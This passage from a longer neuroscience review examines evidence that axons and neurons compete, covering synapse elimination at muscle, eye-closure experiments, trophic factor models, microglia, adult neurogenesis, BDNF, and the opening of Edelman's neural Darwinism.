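Older evidence for competition came from cutting most of a muscle's motor axons at birth. Callaway (1988), in *Regulation of Competitive Interactions During Neuromuscular Synapse Elimination*, reports that the remaining neurons then kept a much greater share of their connections than usual. But van Ooyen cites this kind of experiment in mice, where some branches withdrew from fibres even though no other axon was competing for them. Apparently a neuron can maintain only a limited number of branches, so it loses some even without competition.

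Turney and Lichtman (2012), in *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo*, tested competition at single junctions by removing the axon that was likely to win. They worked on a neck muscle in mice 7–8 days old, when about half the fibres still have more than one axon. The thicker axon usually covers more of the endplate and stays. They killed the thicker axon with a laser focused on a spot about half a micrometre across, which left the other axon unharmed, and in most cases looked at the junction again a day later.

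This worked at 14 junctions. The weaker axons had covered an average of 12% of the endplate, and two of them only 1%. None withdrew, and nearly all spread over the whole endplate within a day. Turney and Lichtman estimated the chance of no withdrawals at less than 3 in 10 million, because smaller axons normally leave about twice as often as larger ones. That estimate is probably too low, since many doomed axons take several days to leave and might still have been there the next day. But it is very unlikely that all of them would have grown anyway, so their growth is good evidence that the stronger axon had been holding them back.

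The loss of a connection remains reversible for a day or two. At 18 other junctions, Turney and Lichtman killed the only remaining axon while a recently withdrawn one still lay nearby. Ten of the withdrawn axons grew back to the endplate, most often those that had not retreated far.

The winner might push other axons off the endplate, or it might fill gaps they leave. To find out, Turney and Lichtman photographed junctions on successive days. In hundreds of attempts, they captured the whole sequence once. One axon had withdrawn by 22 hours, leaving some of its sites empty, and the other axon had covered those sites by 45 hours. Turney and Lichtman think withdrawal may generally come first, although one example is weak evidence for a general rule.

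Further experiments showed that a gap in an axon's contacts with a muscle fibre can prompt growth. In adult mice, Turney and Lichtman destroyed a few of an axon's contacts, uncovering 5–30% of the endplate, and neighbouring branches filled the gap in 12 of 22 cases. A loss this small should not stop a muscle fibre from firing, so the growth signal probably does not depend on the muscle becoming inactive. The signal may come from Schwann cells, the support cells that cover the junction.

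They then asked what would happen if gaps appeared at random. Their simulation divides an endplate among six axons. At each step, one randomly chosen site loses its axon, and the axon on a randomly chosen neighbouring site takes it over. After about 1,000 steps, one axon holds every site. No axon has any advantage, and in the run they illustrate, the winner started with the least territory. Surnames in an isolated village behave the same way. Each generation a few families have no children to carry on the name, and eventually everyone shares one surname, even if no family was healthier or richer than the rest.

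This competition does not select for any trait, but it does involve something like copying. A contact beside a gap gives rise to another contact of the same axon, so contacts multiply and pass on their identity. However, no new kinds of axon appear, and the process stops once one axon is left.

### Silent axons that win

Real axons differ, most obviously in how active they are. Sanes, Buffelli and colleagues (2003) weakened a minority of the motor neurons supplying muscles in mice by deleting their gene for an enzyme that makes acetylcholine. When a normal axon and a weakened one shared a muscle fibre, the normal axon usually won.

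Ribchester and Taxt (1983) had reached a similar conclusion in *Motor unit size and synaptic competition in rat lumbrical muscles*, by letting active and inactive axons grow back into the same muscle in adult rats. Active terminals seemed to have an advantage over inactive ones.

But Callaway, Soha and Van Essen (1987), in *Competition favouring inactive over active motor neurons during synapse elimination*, found the opposite in newborn rabbits. They silenced a small fraction of the motor neurons that supply the soleus, a calf muscle, for four days during the period of elimination. *Differential loss of neuromuscular connections according to activity level and spinal position* (1989) describes the method. A plug containing tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve impulses, silenced the axons in one spinal nerve. The researchers then measured how hard the muscle twitched when they stimulated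 a single neuron, since a neuron that supplies more muscle fibres produces a stronger twitch. The silenced neurons had motor units more than 50% larger than normal.

The silenced neurons still had unusually large motor units after the block had worn off and every muscle fibre had only one axon. Silence had therefore not merely delayed the elimination of surplus connections. The silenced neurons had kept connections that active ones would otherwise have won.

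Mark Barber and Jeff Lichtman proposed a reconciliation in 1999, which van Ooyen reviews. In their model, an axon that fires more does more damage to its rivals on a fibre, but firing also uses up a limited resource that the neuron must share among all its branches. A very active neuron can therefore win individual contests early on but be unable to maintain many branches later. A quiet neuron has more of the resource available for each branch. This would also explain why, in adult muscles, the neurons that fire most often have the smallest motor units.

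The model might also explain the 2003 result. The weakened neurons could still fire, so they may have had the disadvantage of activity without its advantage, whereas the rabbits' silenced neurons avoided that disadvantage. But nobody has identified the resource, and van Ooyen found little experimental support for another assumption, that axons compete only when they fire at different times. Later work gives that assumption some support, because synchronous firing suppressed elimination at new junctions in adult rats.

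Another explanation depends on whether the muscle fibre fires. In a 1995 model by Stollberg, a synapse gets stronger when it and the fibre are both active or both silent, and weaker when only one of them is active. Early in development the synapses are too weak to make the fibre fire, so those of the busiest axons weaken most. But many fibres in the simulation keep more than one axon, which is a problem for the model.

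Activity may influence the competition without driving it. In *Some reminiscences on studies of age-dependent and activity-dependent degeneration*, Richard Ribchester recalls that in the 1990s most researchers thought differences in activity largely determined which axon won. He and his colleagues then silenced a regenerating nerve, the intact nerve already on the muscle, and the muscle itself. Silent terminals still displaced other silent terminals. These were adult muscles recovering from injury, so newborn muscles may differ, but the result rules out any theory in which an axon must be active to displace another.

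### Shared supplies and direct attack

If activity is not essential, axons must be able to compete without it. They could use up a shared supply of trophic factor or harm one another directly, as sympathetic neurons may do. Van Ooyen adds competition for space, like that among birds for a limited number of nesting holes.

The best evidence that axons compete for a shared supply of trophic factor comes from mice whose muscles make extra GDNF, a trophic factor outside the neurotrophin family. Their muscle fibres keep several axons for about two weeks longer than normal. This does not prove that axons normally compete for GDNF, because a large dose of almost any growth-promoting substance might delay their withdrawal.

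When researchers block the acetylcholine receptors on part of an endplate, the axon loses its contacts there, but only if a substantial part remains unblocked. If they block the whole endplate, the contacts stay. The active part therefore seems to harm the silent part, which direct interference would explain. Quyen Nguyen and Lichtman suggested in 1996 that each active contact sends out a punishment signal that spreads a short way and a protection signal that spreads less far. Li and colleagues describe a similar proposal for the cortex, where inactive axon endings may receive an inhibitory signal from active ones and need the enzyme JAK2 to disappear.

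Evidence that axons compete for space is weaker. Elimination proceeds normally in several kinds of mice that lack molecules thought to hold axons in place.

The shared-supply account is the easiest to make precise, and a model that van Ooyen and David Willshaw published in 1999 shows what it requires. Several axons contact one target, which releases a trophic factor. Each axon binds the factor with receptors, and binding makes the axon grow, which gives it more receptors. For each axon, let *C* be the number of receptors that have bound the factor, *R* the number still free, and *F* the rate at which the axon adds receptors. Let *L* be the concentration of free factor around the target, which all the axons share. The net rate of binding is *N* = *bLR* − *uC*, where *b* and *u* measure how readily the factor binds and comes loose. The model then has four equations:

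- d*C*/d*t* = *N* − *pC*
- d*R*/d*t* = *F* − *gR* − *N*
- d*L*/d*t* = *s* − *qL* − (the sum of *N* over all axons)/*v*
- *T* × d*F*/d*t* = *AC*^*m*/(*K*^*m* + *C*^*m*) − *F*

Here *p*, *g* and *q* are the rates at which bound receptors, free receptors and free factor break down, *s* is the rate at which the target releases the factor, and *v* is the volume of the space around it. In the last equation, which describes growth, *T* sets how slowly the axon responds, and *A*, *K* and *m* set how strongly growth depends on the amount of bound factor.

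A single winner is certain if *m* = 1 and *K* is much larger than *C*, so that growth stays proportional to bound factor and never levels off. To see why, suppose an axon is neither growing nor shrinking. The first two equations and the last can then all hold only if

*L* = *g*(*u* + *p*) / [*b*(*A*/*K* − *p*)]

This is the axon's break-even level. The axon grows when there is more free factor than this and shrinks when there is less. Suppose that *b*, *g*, *u* and *p* all equal 1, and that *A*/*K* is 3 for one axon and 2 for another. The first breaks even at 2/(3 − 1) = 1 and the second at 2/(2 − 1) = 2. Both may grow at first, but the first keeps growing and using up factor until the level drops to 1, which is too low for the second to maintain itself. The two cannot coexist, because *L* cannot be 1 and 2 at once.

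Increasing the supply of trophic factor does not save the loser. If the target releases twice as much, the winner grows until it has used up the extra, and the level returns to 1. This contradicts the common idea that competition occurs simply because a target makes too little factor. In this version of the model, the outcome depends on the winner being able to grow without limit.

If growth levels off, several axons can survive, and a larger supply of the factor can support more of them. When *m* = 2, the outcome can also depend on the starting conditions, so an axon with a big enough head start can outcompete one that uses the factor better. This resembles the feedback proposed for sympathetic neurons, where a small early lead grows into a large one.

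Axons can coexist on a large target if they are far enough apart not to draw on the same local supply. This may be why, in a rabbit ganglion near the eye, neurons without dendrites end up with one axon each, while neurons with many dendrites keep several. The model's main weakness is that it gives each axon only one target, whereas a motor neuron has to maintain branches on many muscle fibres at once.

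### Closing one eye

The visual cortex provides the classic evidence that experience can influence this competition. Axons from the two eyes end in separate layers of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Other axons carry the signals from there to layer 4 of the visual cortex. In young kittens, the axons for the left and right eyes overlap in layer 4. They later separate into alternating stripes, called ocular dominance columns, in which cells respond mainly to one eye.

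David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in 1963 that when they sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut, very few cells in its visual cortex later responded to that eye. Anatomical studies showed that the stripes of cortex serving the closed eye had shrunk, while those serving the open eye had grown. To test whether disuse alone caused the loss, Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes in other kittens, and many cells still responded to light. Closing an eye is therefore much more damaging when the other stays open, as one would expect if the two eyes compete.

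They also made kittens squint, so that both eyes could see but rarely sent matching signals. According to Callaway, the inputs from the two eyes separated more completely than normal. Neither eye had been deprived of light, so the timing of their signals must matter as well as the amount.

The less active eye sometimes wins. Van Ooyen cites an experiment in which the closed eye gained the advantage after researchers silenced the cortical cells. An active axon that failed to excite its target did worse than a quiet one, which is also an assumption of Stollberg's model of muscle. Brown University's *Use them and lose them* (1999) describes research in which inappropriate activity caused more loss of connections than silence did. Closing an eyelid weakened the eye's connections more than silencing the eye with a drug did, probably because a closed eye continues to send disorderly signals. *Local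 and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* cites evidence that an inactive synapse disappears only if other inputs to the same cell are active.

Competition between the eyes may not create the columns, though. Blocking all impulses from both eyes of kittens prevented columns from forming, while monkeys raised in darkness developed them normally, which suggested that spontaneous firing was enough. But Justin Crowley and Lawrence Katz found in 1999 that ferrets developed columns even after losing both eyes early in development. They suggested that chemical guidance cues first establish the columns and that activity later maintains and adjusts them. The eye-closure experiments show that axons compete during that later adjustment, but do not establish that competition forms the columns initially.

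### Adding and blocking TrkB ligands

Researchers looked for a trophic factor behind this competition and concentrated on BDNF and NT-4, the two main ligands (binding molecules) of the receptor TrkB. In 1995, Robert Cabelli and colleagues infused each into the visual cortex of cats, and ocular dominance columns did not form nearby. Two years later they infused molecules that capture TrkB's natural ligands, and again columns did not form.

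If axons compete for trophic factor, too much and too little of it should have the same effect. When there is plenty, neither eye's axons withdraw, so they continue to overlap. When there is almost none, both eyes' axons lose their connections. Van Ooyen interprets the experiments this way, and adds that extra trophic factor also reduces the effect of closing one eye.

The infusions don't prove that axons normally compete for TrkB ligands, because these ligands also make axons branch. Flooding the cortex with them might blur the columns simply by stimulating growth. NGF, which acts mainly through a different receptor, TrkA, is also a candidate, since it abolished the effects of closing an eye in rats. A much stronger test would be to measure how much of each factor the axons from each eye take up before the columns separate.

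If axons do compete for these factors, a lasting overlap after the infusions would also imply that growth levels off, so that one eye's axons could not use up the extra factor. In the model with unlimited growth, extra factor could only delay the loser's disappearance.

### Changeux's selective stabilization

In 1973 Jean-Pierre Changeux, Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin turned the idea that activity determines which synapses last into a general theory called selective stabilization. They proposed that genes specify which kinds of neurons can connect, that development then produces more synapses than the adult will keep, and that learning consists of stabilizing some of them.

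In the theory, a synapse can be labile, stable or degenerate. Only labile and stable synapses transmit impulses. A labile synapse can become stable or degenerate, and a stable one can become labile again, but degeneration is irreversible.

How a synapse moves between states depends on the total activity that has reached the receiving cell through all its synapses over a preceding period. Each synapse's future therefore depends partly on the others. This general rule does not specify a mechanism, and it does not guarantee that one synapse's gain will be another's loss.

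Changeux, Courrège and Danchin also argued that different wirings can produce the same behaviour. Two animals with the same genes may start with slightly different labile synapses and stabilize different sets of them, yet respond to the same input in the same way. For example, a neuron might keep its connections to muscle fibres 1 and 4 in one mouse and to fibres 2 and 3 in its identical twin. If all four fibres pull equally hard, the neuron produces the same force in both mice.

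In 2009, Ju Lu, Lichtman and colleagues mapped every motor axon's branches in a small ear muscle of mice and found that the wiring differed from mouse to mouse, and even between the left and right muscles of the same mouse. This variation supports the claim for muscles, where many fibres are interchangeable. It is harder to know how far the claim extends to the cortex, where swapping two connections could change what a cell responds to.

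In 1983, Changeux published a mathematical version for muscle with Jean-Luc Gouzé and Jean-Michel Lasry. In their model, each axon terminal converts a limited supply from the muscle fibre into a stabilizing substance. The more of this substance a terminal has, the faster it makes more, and the terminal becomes permanent when the amount reaches a threshold. In the simulations, small initial differences grow until only one terminal is stable. But van Ooyen notes that this works only if the threshold is set carefully relative to the model's other values. The model also predicts that more active neurons will have larger motor units, whereas in adult muscles they have smaller ones.

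Selective stabilization is subset selection, since activity determines which existing synapses are kept. Synapse elimination in muscle fits this only partly, because the winning axon grows new contacts, and in Turney and Lichtman's experiments, axons that had already withdrawn came back. A defender of the theory could count the contacts formed in both cases as new labile synapses, but then growth and selection would have to happen together, rather than a surplus forming first and activity pruning it afterwards.

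### Purkinje cells with and without GluD2

Neurons can also compete for inputs, and the cerebellum is a good place to test this. Besides its climbing fibres, each Purkinje cell receives signals from many thin axons called parallel fibres. These release the protein Cbln1, which binds to the receptor GluD2 on the Purkinje cell and helps synapses form.

In 2021, Yukari Takeo and colleagues published the mosaic experiment that Li and colleagues cite, in which they deleted GluD2 from a few scattered Purkinje cells in mice. The cells without GluD2 grew too few branches in the deeper part of the layer where Purkinje cells spread their dendrites, and too many nearer the surface. When every Purkinje cell lacked GluD2, their dendrites looked largely normal.

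A cell's dendrites therefore develop abnormally only when its neighbours have an advantage over it. This is probably because cells with GluD2 form synapses with parallel fibres more easily, and these synapses encourage dendrites to grow. A cell without GluD2 loses this competition in the deeper region and grows towards the surface instead. Takeo and colleagues found that a simulation based on competition for synapses reproduced most of this pattern.

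Mice without any GluD2 have normal-looking Purkinje cell dendrites, but they have fewer parallel-fibre synapses and poor coordination, and many of their Purkinje cells keep more than one climbing fibre. Losing GluD2 therefore does harm even when every cell lacks it, but the shape of a cell's dendrites depends on how much GluD2 it has relative to its neighbours. Because the experiment created this difference artificially, it shows that Purkinje cells can compete in this way, but not how much their natural differences affect the outcome.

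### Do microglia choose which synapses go?

An axon that loses the competition for a muscle fibre sheds bits of itself as it withdraws, and nearby support cells take them in. In the brain, much of the research on how the remains of losing synapses are removed has focused on microglia, immune cells that engulf debris and microbes.

Dorothy Schafer and colleagues reported in 2012 that microglia in the thalamus of young mice contained pieces of axons from the eyes. When the researchers made one eye less active than the other, the microglia engulfed more material from the less active eye's axons. In mice without a receptor that microglia use to recognise material for removal, the microglia engulfed less, and the mice kept more connections than normal. These results suggested that microglia help select synapses for elimination, an idea that became very influential.

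However, microglia that contain pieces of axon might only have cleaned up after synapses that had already separated. Removing the microglia altogether is a more direct test of whether they cause the loss. In 2025, Mary O'Keeffe and colleagues reported on mice with a genetic change that prevents microglia from developing. Inputs from the two eyes separated normally in the thalamus, and synapse numbers and maturation in the cortex and hippocampus were largely normal. In 2024, Marta Surala and colleagues had found normal synapse density in the hippocampus of similar mice, although signalling between the neurons had changed.

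These results make it hard to argue that the brain needs microglia to eliminate synapses. Microglia could still have a role in a normal brain, because other cells, such as astrocytes, may take over if microglia are missing from the start. Removing microglia quickly, just before elimination begins, would give other cells less time to take over.

The signal that marks a synapse for removal may come from the neuron. In *Activity-dependent synapse elimination requires caspase-3 activation*, Yu, Gutu and colleagues (2025) found that blocking transmission in the developing visual pathway of mice activated caspase-3 in the receiving neurons. This enzyme takes part in apoptosis, but here it acts without killing the cell. Mice without the enzyme failed to eliminate synapses normally, and their microglia engulfed fewer inactive synapses. Since eliminating synapses seems to require caspase-3 but not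 microglia, the neuron probably does more than the microglia to determine which synapses are removed.

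## Adult brains: newborn neurons and changing trophic needs

Most neurons in an adult mouse's brain are about as old as the mouse, and the period when many neurons of that generation died ended within weeks of birth. The dentate gyrus is an exception. It is part of the hippocampus, a region mammals need to form memories, and its stem cells produce neurons throughout a rodent's life. Many of these new neurons die. If any neurons in the adult brain compete to survive, these are the most likely candidates.

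### When newborn granule cells die

The new cells become granule cells, the main excitatory neurons of the dentate gyrus. Researchers label them with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, then count the labelled cells at later ages. Such studies have usually found that 30–50% of the cells survive to 30 days, according to *Localized hypoxia within the subgranular zone determines the early survival*.

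Most newborn neurons die too young to compete for synapses. The same paper reports that two-thirds of the deaths occur in the first week and that three-day-old cells show no detectable neural activity. It attributes early survival to metabolic conditions in the surrounding tissue. *A simulation model of neuroprogenitor proliferation dynamics predicts age-related loss* reports that 40–56% of newborn cells disappeared between days 2 and 4 in mice aged from one month to a year.

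The later deaths are better candidates, because they happen while the cells are forming synapses. *Differential Structural Development of Adult-Born Septal Hippocampal Granule Cells* reports that, of the granule cells present on day 7, 65% remained on day 14, 39% on day 28 and 14% on day 35. The number then held steady until day 77. Ciric, Cahill and Snyder (2019) point out in *Dentate gyrus neurons that are born at the peak of development* that adult-born cells in rats also persist indefinitely once they reach one month. Granule cells born when the rat is about a week old, however, are stable at first but can die in adulthood.

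*Control of adult neurogenesis by programmed cell death in the mammalian brain* (Ryu, Hong and colleagues, 2016) describes a comparison of normal mice with Bax-deficient mice, in which the death of newborn neurons is blocked. At two months, both groups had similar numbers of cells in the dentate gyrus, but by twelve months the Bax-deficient mice had twice as many. The extra cells evidently fitted in, so lack of physical space is probably not what kills newborn neurons in normal mice.

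However, a cell that survives may not mature. In the subcallosal zone, just beneath the cortex, virtually all newborn neurons die. Those that survive in Bax-deficient mice never become working neurons. Ryu and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of trophic support.

### Deleting NMDA receptors from single cells

The NMDA receptor responds to glutamate, but it lets calcium into a cell only when the cell is already excited. In *NMDA-receptor-mediated, cell-specific integration of new neurons in adult dentate gyrus*, Tashiro, Sandler and colleagues (2006) used a retrovirus, which works only in dividing cells, to remove a gene for an essential part of the receptor from scattered newborn neurons in mice. Fewer of the altered cells survived, and the receptor affected survival only during a short period soon after a cell's birth.

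Mu, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct roles of NMDA receptors at different stages of granule cell development*, place this period at two to three weeks, just as the first dendritic spines appear. By day 21, the number of cells without NMDA receptors had fallen to 5% of its day 7 level. Extra Bcl-2, a protein that protects cells from apoptosis, kept these cells alive, but they had few spines.

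Bcl-2 also saved normal cells that would have died, so their spine density can be roughly compared with that of the natural survivors. Normally, 70% of the cells present on day 14 were gone by day 28, and the remaining cells averaged 2.13 spines per micrometre of dendrite. When Bcl-2 kept all of them alive, the average was 1.39. If 30% of these cells were natural survivors with the usual 2.13, the rest must have averaged about 1.1, or half as many. This estimate assumes that extra Bcl-2 does not itself reduce the number of spines. It is also unclear whether having few spines caused the cells to die or was a sign that they were already failing.

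Other experiments make the first explanation more likely. *Neuroligin-1 knockdown reduces survival of adult-generated newborn hippocampal neurons* describes the effect of reducing a protein that helps build synapses. *LTP induction within a narrow critical period of immature stages* reports that strongly stimulating the incoming axons saved new neurons in adult rats, but only during a short period while the neurons were immature.

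None of this requires competition, since each cell might simply need a certain amount of input. Tashiro and colleagues nevertheless concluded that survival is "competitively regulated". In *Enhanced plasticity of mature granule cells reduces survival of newborn neurons*, Kleine Borgmann, Gräff and colleagues (2016) reported that a drug that blocks NMDA receptors everywhere partly rescues newborn neurons that lack these receptors. Lacking a receptor's function is apparently less of a handicap when neighbouring cells lack it too, as with the dendrites of Purkinje cells that lack GluD2.

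If cells without the receptor were handicapped only relative to their neighbours, deleting it from every granule cell should remove the handicap. In *Role of NMDA Receptors in Adult Neurogenesis and Normal Development*, Åmellem, Yovianto and colleagues (2021) studied mice whose granule cells generally lacked the receptor. Newborn cells' survival between days 7 and 28 was still well below normal. These mice had lacked the receptor since their first weeks of life and had a smaller dentate gyrus, so other abnormalities may have contributed. But the result suggests that newborn cells need some NMDA signalling whether or not their neighbours have it, so survival may depend on a fixed minimum as well as on competition.

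### Competition with mature granule cells

In the embryo, neurons compete with others of about the same age, but a newborn granule cell in the adult brain joins a circuit where mature cells already have most of the connections. In the Salk Institute's *Life and death in the hippocampus* (2006), Fred Gage, whose laboratory did the NMDA receptor experiment, said young cells compete both with one another and with mature cells.

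Anatomy suggests how new granule cells might compete with mature ones for input. Granule cells receive most of their input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region. Thin extensions from a new cell's dendrites grow towards synapses that entorhinal axons have already formed with mature cells. For a while one axon ending may connect to both cells, but later it probably connects to only one.

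Kleine Borgmann and colleagues tested this by giving the mature cells an advantage. They used mice with an added gene that, when switched on, made synapses on mature granule cells strengthen more easily. One week after labelling, these mice had about as many newborn cells as controls (1,138 versus 1,184), but after three weeks they had 465, compared with 808 in controls. Their new cells also had shorter dendrites and therefore fewer spines, an estimated 131 per cell compared with 196 in controls.

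The added gene was active throughout the forebrain, including the entorhinal cortex, so changed input could have harmed the new cells without any competition. The same year, Kathleen McAvoy, Amar Sahay and colleagues published experiments that make this explanation less likely. They weakened the mature cells by removing some of their spines, and more new neurons joined the circuit. In one experiment, they did this by deleting the gene *Rac1* from mature granule cells. More newborn neurons survived, although the mature cells were as active as before and the stem cells divided at the usual rate.

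These two studies are the best evidence that neurons still compete for survival in the adult brain. The scarce resource seems to be synapses with entorhinal axons, although these synapses may also bring trophic support. Li and colleagues suggest that well-connected cells receive more of it.

The selection can continue for life because stem cells keep supplying candidates, but it is still subset selection, because the survivors leave no offspring.

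### Do adult humans make new neurons?

Researchers are not certain that adult humans have any newborn neurons to compete. Some evidence that they do comes from carbon-14 dating. Nuclear tests raised the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere, and dividing cells built it into their DNA, so researchers can estimate when a cell was born. Ryu and colleagues cite an estimate from this method that 700 new neurons form in each hippocampus every day.

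In 2018, two groups looked for new neurons in human tissue and reached opposite conclusions. Shawn Sorrells, Arturo Alvarez-Buylla and colleagues examined 59 samples from people of various ages and found no new neurons in the adults, according to The Swaddle's *The Brain’s Learning and Memory Region Stops Growing in Infancy*. Maura Boldrini and colleagues reported thousands of immature neurons even in older adults. *Neurogenesis and Neuroinflammation in Dialogue* still describes the human evidence as "strikingly divided".

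Researchers have since measured gene activity in individual cell nuclei, but the results depend partly on how they analyze the data. *Survey of transcriptome analyses of hippocampal neurogenesis* lists three human datasets in which software that groups similar cells found no distinct group of immature granule cells. Another team trained software on known examples and found such cells at every age. That method is better at detecting rare cells, but it measures how closely a cell resembles the examples, which does not prove that the cell is new. *The Neurogenic Niche* notes that neurons mature unusually slowly in primates, so an immature neuron in an adult could be years old.

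Dividing progenitors are harder to dismiss as evidence that adults make new neurons. HuffPost's *Ο εγκέφαλος μπορεί να δημιουργεί νέους νευρώνες ακόμη και σε προχωρημένη ηλικία* reports that Ionut Dumitru and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute searched for these cells for seven years and found them in people of different ages. Their paper appeared in July 2025. Infobae's *El cerebro de un ‘superanciano’ genera más neuronas* (2026) describes another team's analysis, published in February 2026, of almost 356,000 cell nuclei from five groups of people. Older people with exceptional memories had more immature neurons than other healthy older people. People with Alzheimer's disease had more stem cells than healthy adults but far fewer immature neurons, as if the cells stopped developing partway.

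Sorrells remains unconvinced. Wprost's *Mózg seniorów zaskakuje naukowców* quotes his objection that nobody has seen one of these cells turn into the next. Staci Bilbo of Duke University adds that any new cells might die before they become useful.

Some adult humans probably make new hippocampal neurons at a low rate. But studies of postmortem tissue capture each cell at a single moment, so they cannot show whether these newborn neurons compete, or even how many survive.

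### Why mature neurons need less support

Sympathetic neurons stop needing NGF at about four weeks, partly because by then they make very little Apaf-1. The brain undergoes a similar change. In 2017 Kristopher Sarosiek, Anthony Letai and colleagues exposed mitochondria from mouse tissues to signals that trigger apoptosis. Mitochondria from young brains responded readily, but those from adult brains hardly did. By adulthood, the brain had almost stopped making the proteins that carry out apoptosis. This decline cannot apply to every cell, since newborn granule cells in an adult brain still die through Bax.

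Vassiliki Nikoletopoulou, Yves-Alain Barde and colleagues reported in 2010 that the receptors TrkA and TrkC cause developing neurons to die when the matching neurotrophin is missing, but TrkB does not. Sympathetic and many sensory neurons carry TrkA or TrkC. TrkB is the main Trk receptor in the brain, so most neurons there may never have depended on BDNF the way a sympathetic neuron depends on NGF.

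Studies of mice without BDNF support this. Mice that lack it throughout the body usually die soon after birth, but in 2010 Stefanie Rauskolb, Barde and colleagues described mice that lacked it only in the brain and spinal cord. These mice lived for months and kept most of their neurons, although their behaviour was abnormal. Neurons in the striatum had much simpler dendrites and fewer spines, while pyramidal cells in the hippocampus were nearly normal. Jessica Gorski, Kevin Jones and colleagues had earlier deleted BDNF from the cortex. Pyramidal cells there grew normal dendrites at first, but these had shrunk by five weeks of age.

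These animals lost BDNF before they matured, so their problems could have begun during development. In 2004, Lisa Monteggia and colleagues removed BDNF from the forebrains of adult mice. The mice still had trouble with learning that depends on the hippocampus, though less than mice that had lost BDNF earlier.

Removing TrkB can be more damaging. When Baoji Xu and colleagues deleted it mainly from pyramidal cells, the dendrites changed first, and then one population of cortical neurons seemed to disappear while another survived. Xu's team inferred the loss from a marker protein, so some of those cells may have stopped making the marker instead of dying. Matteo Bergami and colleagues found in 2008 that newborn granule cells without TrkB grew fewer dendrites and spines and were later less likely to survive.

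### Cholinergic neurons and the NGF trials

A few kinds of mature neuron seem to rely on trophic factors for longer. The best known are the cholinergic neurons of the basal forebrain, which release acetylcholine in the cortex and hippocampus and take up NGF from those targets through TrkA. In the 1980s several groups cut the axons of these neurons in adult rats, and most of the neurons seemed to vanish unless the rats received NGF.

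The researchers had identified these neurons by staining for proteins such as the enzyme that makes acetylcholine, so a neuron that had stopped making the enzyme would look the same as a dead one. In 1990, Michael Sofroniew and colleagues instead killed the neurons' targets in the hippocampus without cutting the axons. The cholinergic neurons shrank but survived. Surviving support cells might have supplied some NGF, but the result suggests that these neurons need their targets more to stay large and active than to stay alive.

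Cholinergic neurons degenerate in Alzheimer's disease, so NGF was an obvious treatment to try. In the early 1990s, doctors in Stockholm infused it into the fluid-filled spaces of patients' brains, but the infusions caused back pain and weight loss. Mark Tuszynski and colleagues then tried to deliver NGF only where it was needed. In a trial published in 2005, surgeons took skin cells from eight patients, added the gene for NGF and implanted the cells near the cholinergic neurons. Two patients moved during the operation and had bleeding in the brain, and one of them died. The others seemed to decline more slowly afterwards, but there was no control group.

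A controlled trial of 49 patients, reported by Michael Rafii and colleagues in 2018, found no such benefit. About half the patients received a virus carrying the NGF gene and the rest had sham surgery. After two years the groups did not differ in cognition. Autopsies published in 2020 found that the NGF had spread only about a millimetre from the injection sites and had not reached the cholinergic neurons, which may explain the result. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether NGF can help these neurons. Autopsies from earlier trials had found axons growing towards the source of NGF, so even diseased human neurons can respond to it.

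### BDNF and the strength of synapses

In most adult neurons, BDNF affects the strength of synapses more than the neuron's survival. Murray and Holmes (2011), in *An Overview of Brain-Derived Neurotrophic Factor and Implications for Excitotoxic Vulnerability*, describe how this works, drawing mainly on experiments with cultured neurons. Activity at a synapse lets calcium into the receiving cell, and enough calcium makes the cell release BDNF. The BDNF helps the incoming axon release its transmitter. It also leads the receiving cell to put more NMDA receptor subunits into its membrane, so more calcium can enter the next time the synapse is active. This feedback resembles the effect of NGF on TrkA in sympathetic neurons, but here it strengthens a synapse.

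Strong stimulation can strengthen synapses for hours or longer, an effect called long-term potentiation. Mice with too little BDNF show less of it, and restoring BDNF corrects the deficit. Exercise also raises BDNF levels in rats. After three weeks with a running wheel, rats had 86% more in the hippocampus than controls, and two weeks after losing the wheel they still had 33% more.

Pro-BDNF, the uncut precursor, can have the opposite effect. Newton Woo, Bai Lu and colleagues found in 2005 that it promotes lasting weakening of synapses in the hippocampus by acting through p75. In 2012 Lu's group used cultures of frog neurons and muscle to propose how the two forms could make axons compete. In their model, muscle releases pro-BDNF, which makes axon endings retract, but an active ending triggers enzymes that cut it into BDNF, which stabilises that ending. This would supply both the punishment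 and protection signals that some models of synapse elimination require. It is less clear that adult brains work this way, because Tomoya Matsumoto, Barde and colleagues reported in 2008 that neurons in the mouse brain convert pro-BDNF quickly and mostly release the finished form.

The effects of BDNF do not by themselves show that adult synapses compete, because a synapse can gain strength without another losing any. Rosalina Fonseca and colleagues found better evidence in 2004, using slices of rodent hippocampus. A synapse needs newly made proteins to stay strong. When the researchers limited protein production, further strengthening of one group of synapses weakened another group that they had strengthened earlier. Because the researchers created this shortage, it is uncertain how often synapses face one in an undisturbed brain.

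Where such shortages do occur, they lead to differential amplification, and both neurons survive. Competition in which the loser dies seems rare among adult neurons. The only good evidence for it comes from newborn granule cells in rodents, during the cells' first few weeks.

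## Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection and the Darwin machines

In Edelman's theory of neural Darwinism, neuron death plays only a small role, despite the theory's name. Death helps make each developing brain different, but after that, selection works almost entirely by strengthening or weakening synapses. This also seems to be the most common kind of competition between adult neurons.

### From antibodies to brains

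Edelman worked in immunology before he studied the brain. Many biologists once accepted Linus Pauling's 1940 hypothesis that the body makes a single type of antibody, which moulds itself around any foreign substance, or antigen. The antigen thus "instructs" the antibody by determining its shape. Patton and Parisi (1989), in *Brains, computation, and selection*, trace Edelman's use of the word "instruction" to the debate over this hypothesis.

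Edelman's work on the structure of antibodies helped show that Pauling was wrong. The body has millions of different antibodies before an antigen arrives. The antigen binds to the few that happen to fit, and the body then makes many more of those. Macfarlane Burnet had proposed this process, called clonal selection, in the 1950s. Sacks (1993), in *Making up the Mind*, credits Edelman with being the first to demonstrate it, while Patton and Parisi say only that he helped. The more modest claim seems right, since he and Rodney Porter shared the 1972 Nobel Prize for working out the structure of antibodies.

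Instruction is like having a tailor cut a suit to your measurements, while selection is like finding one that fits in a shop with a million suits, none made for you.

Edelman first applied this idea to the brain in 1978, expanded it in *Neural Darwinism* (1987), and summarised his reasons in a 1993 review article of the same name. Brains differ in their fine wiring far more than an engineer could tolerate in a computer. A newborn animal also has no labels to show it where one object ends and another begins. Yet pigeons that have seen a few photographs of fish can pick out fish in many new ones without being given a definition. Edelman concluded that the brain cannot be a computer following instructions, and that the variation between brains is the raw material for selection.

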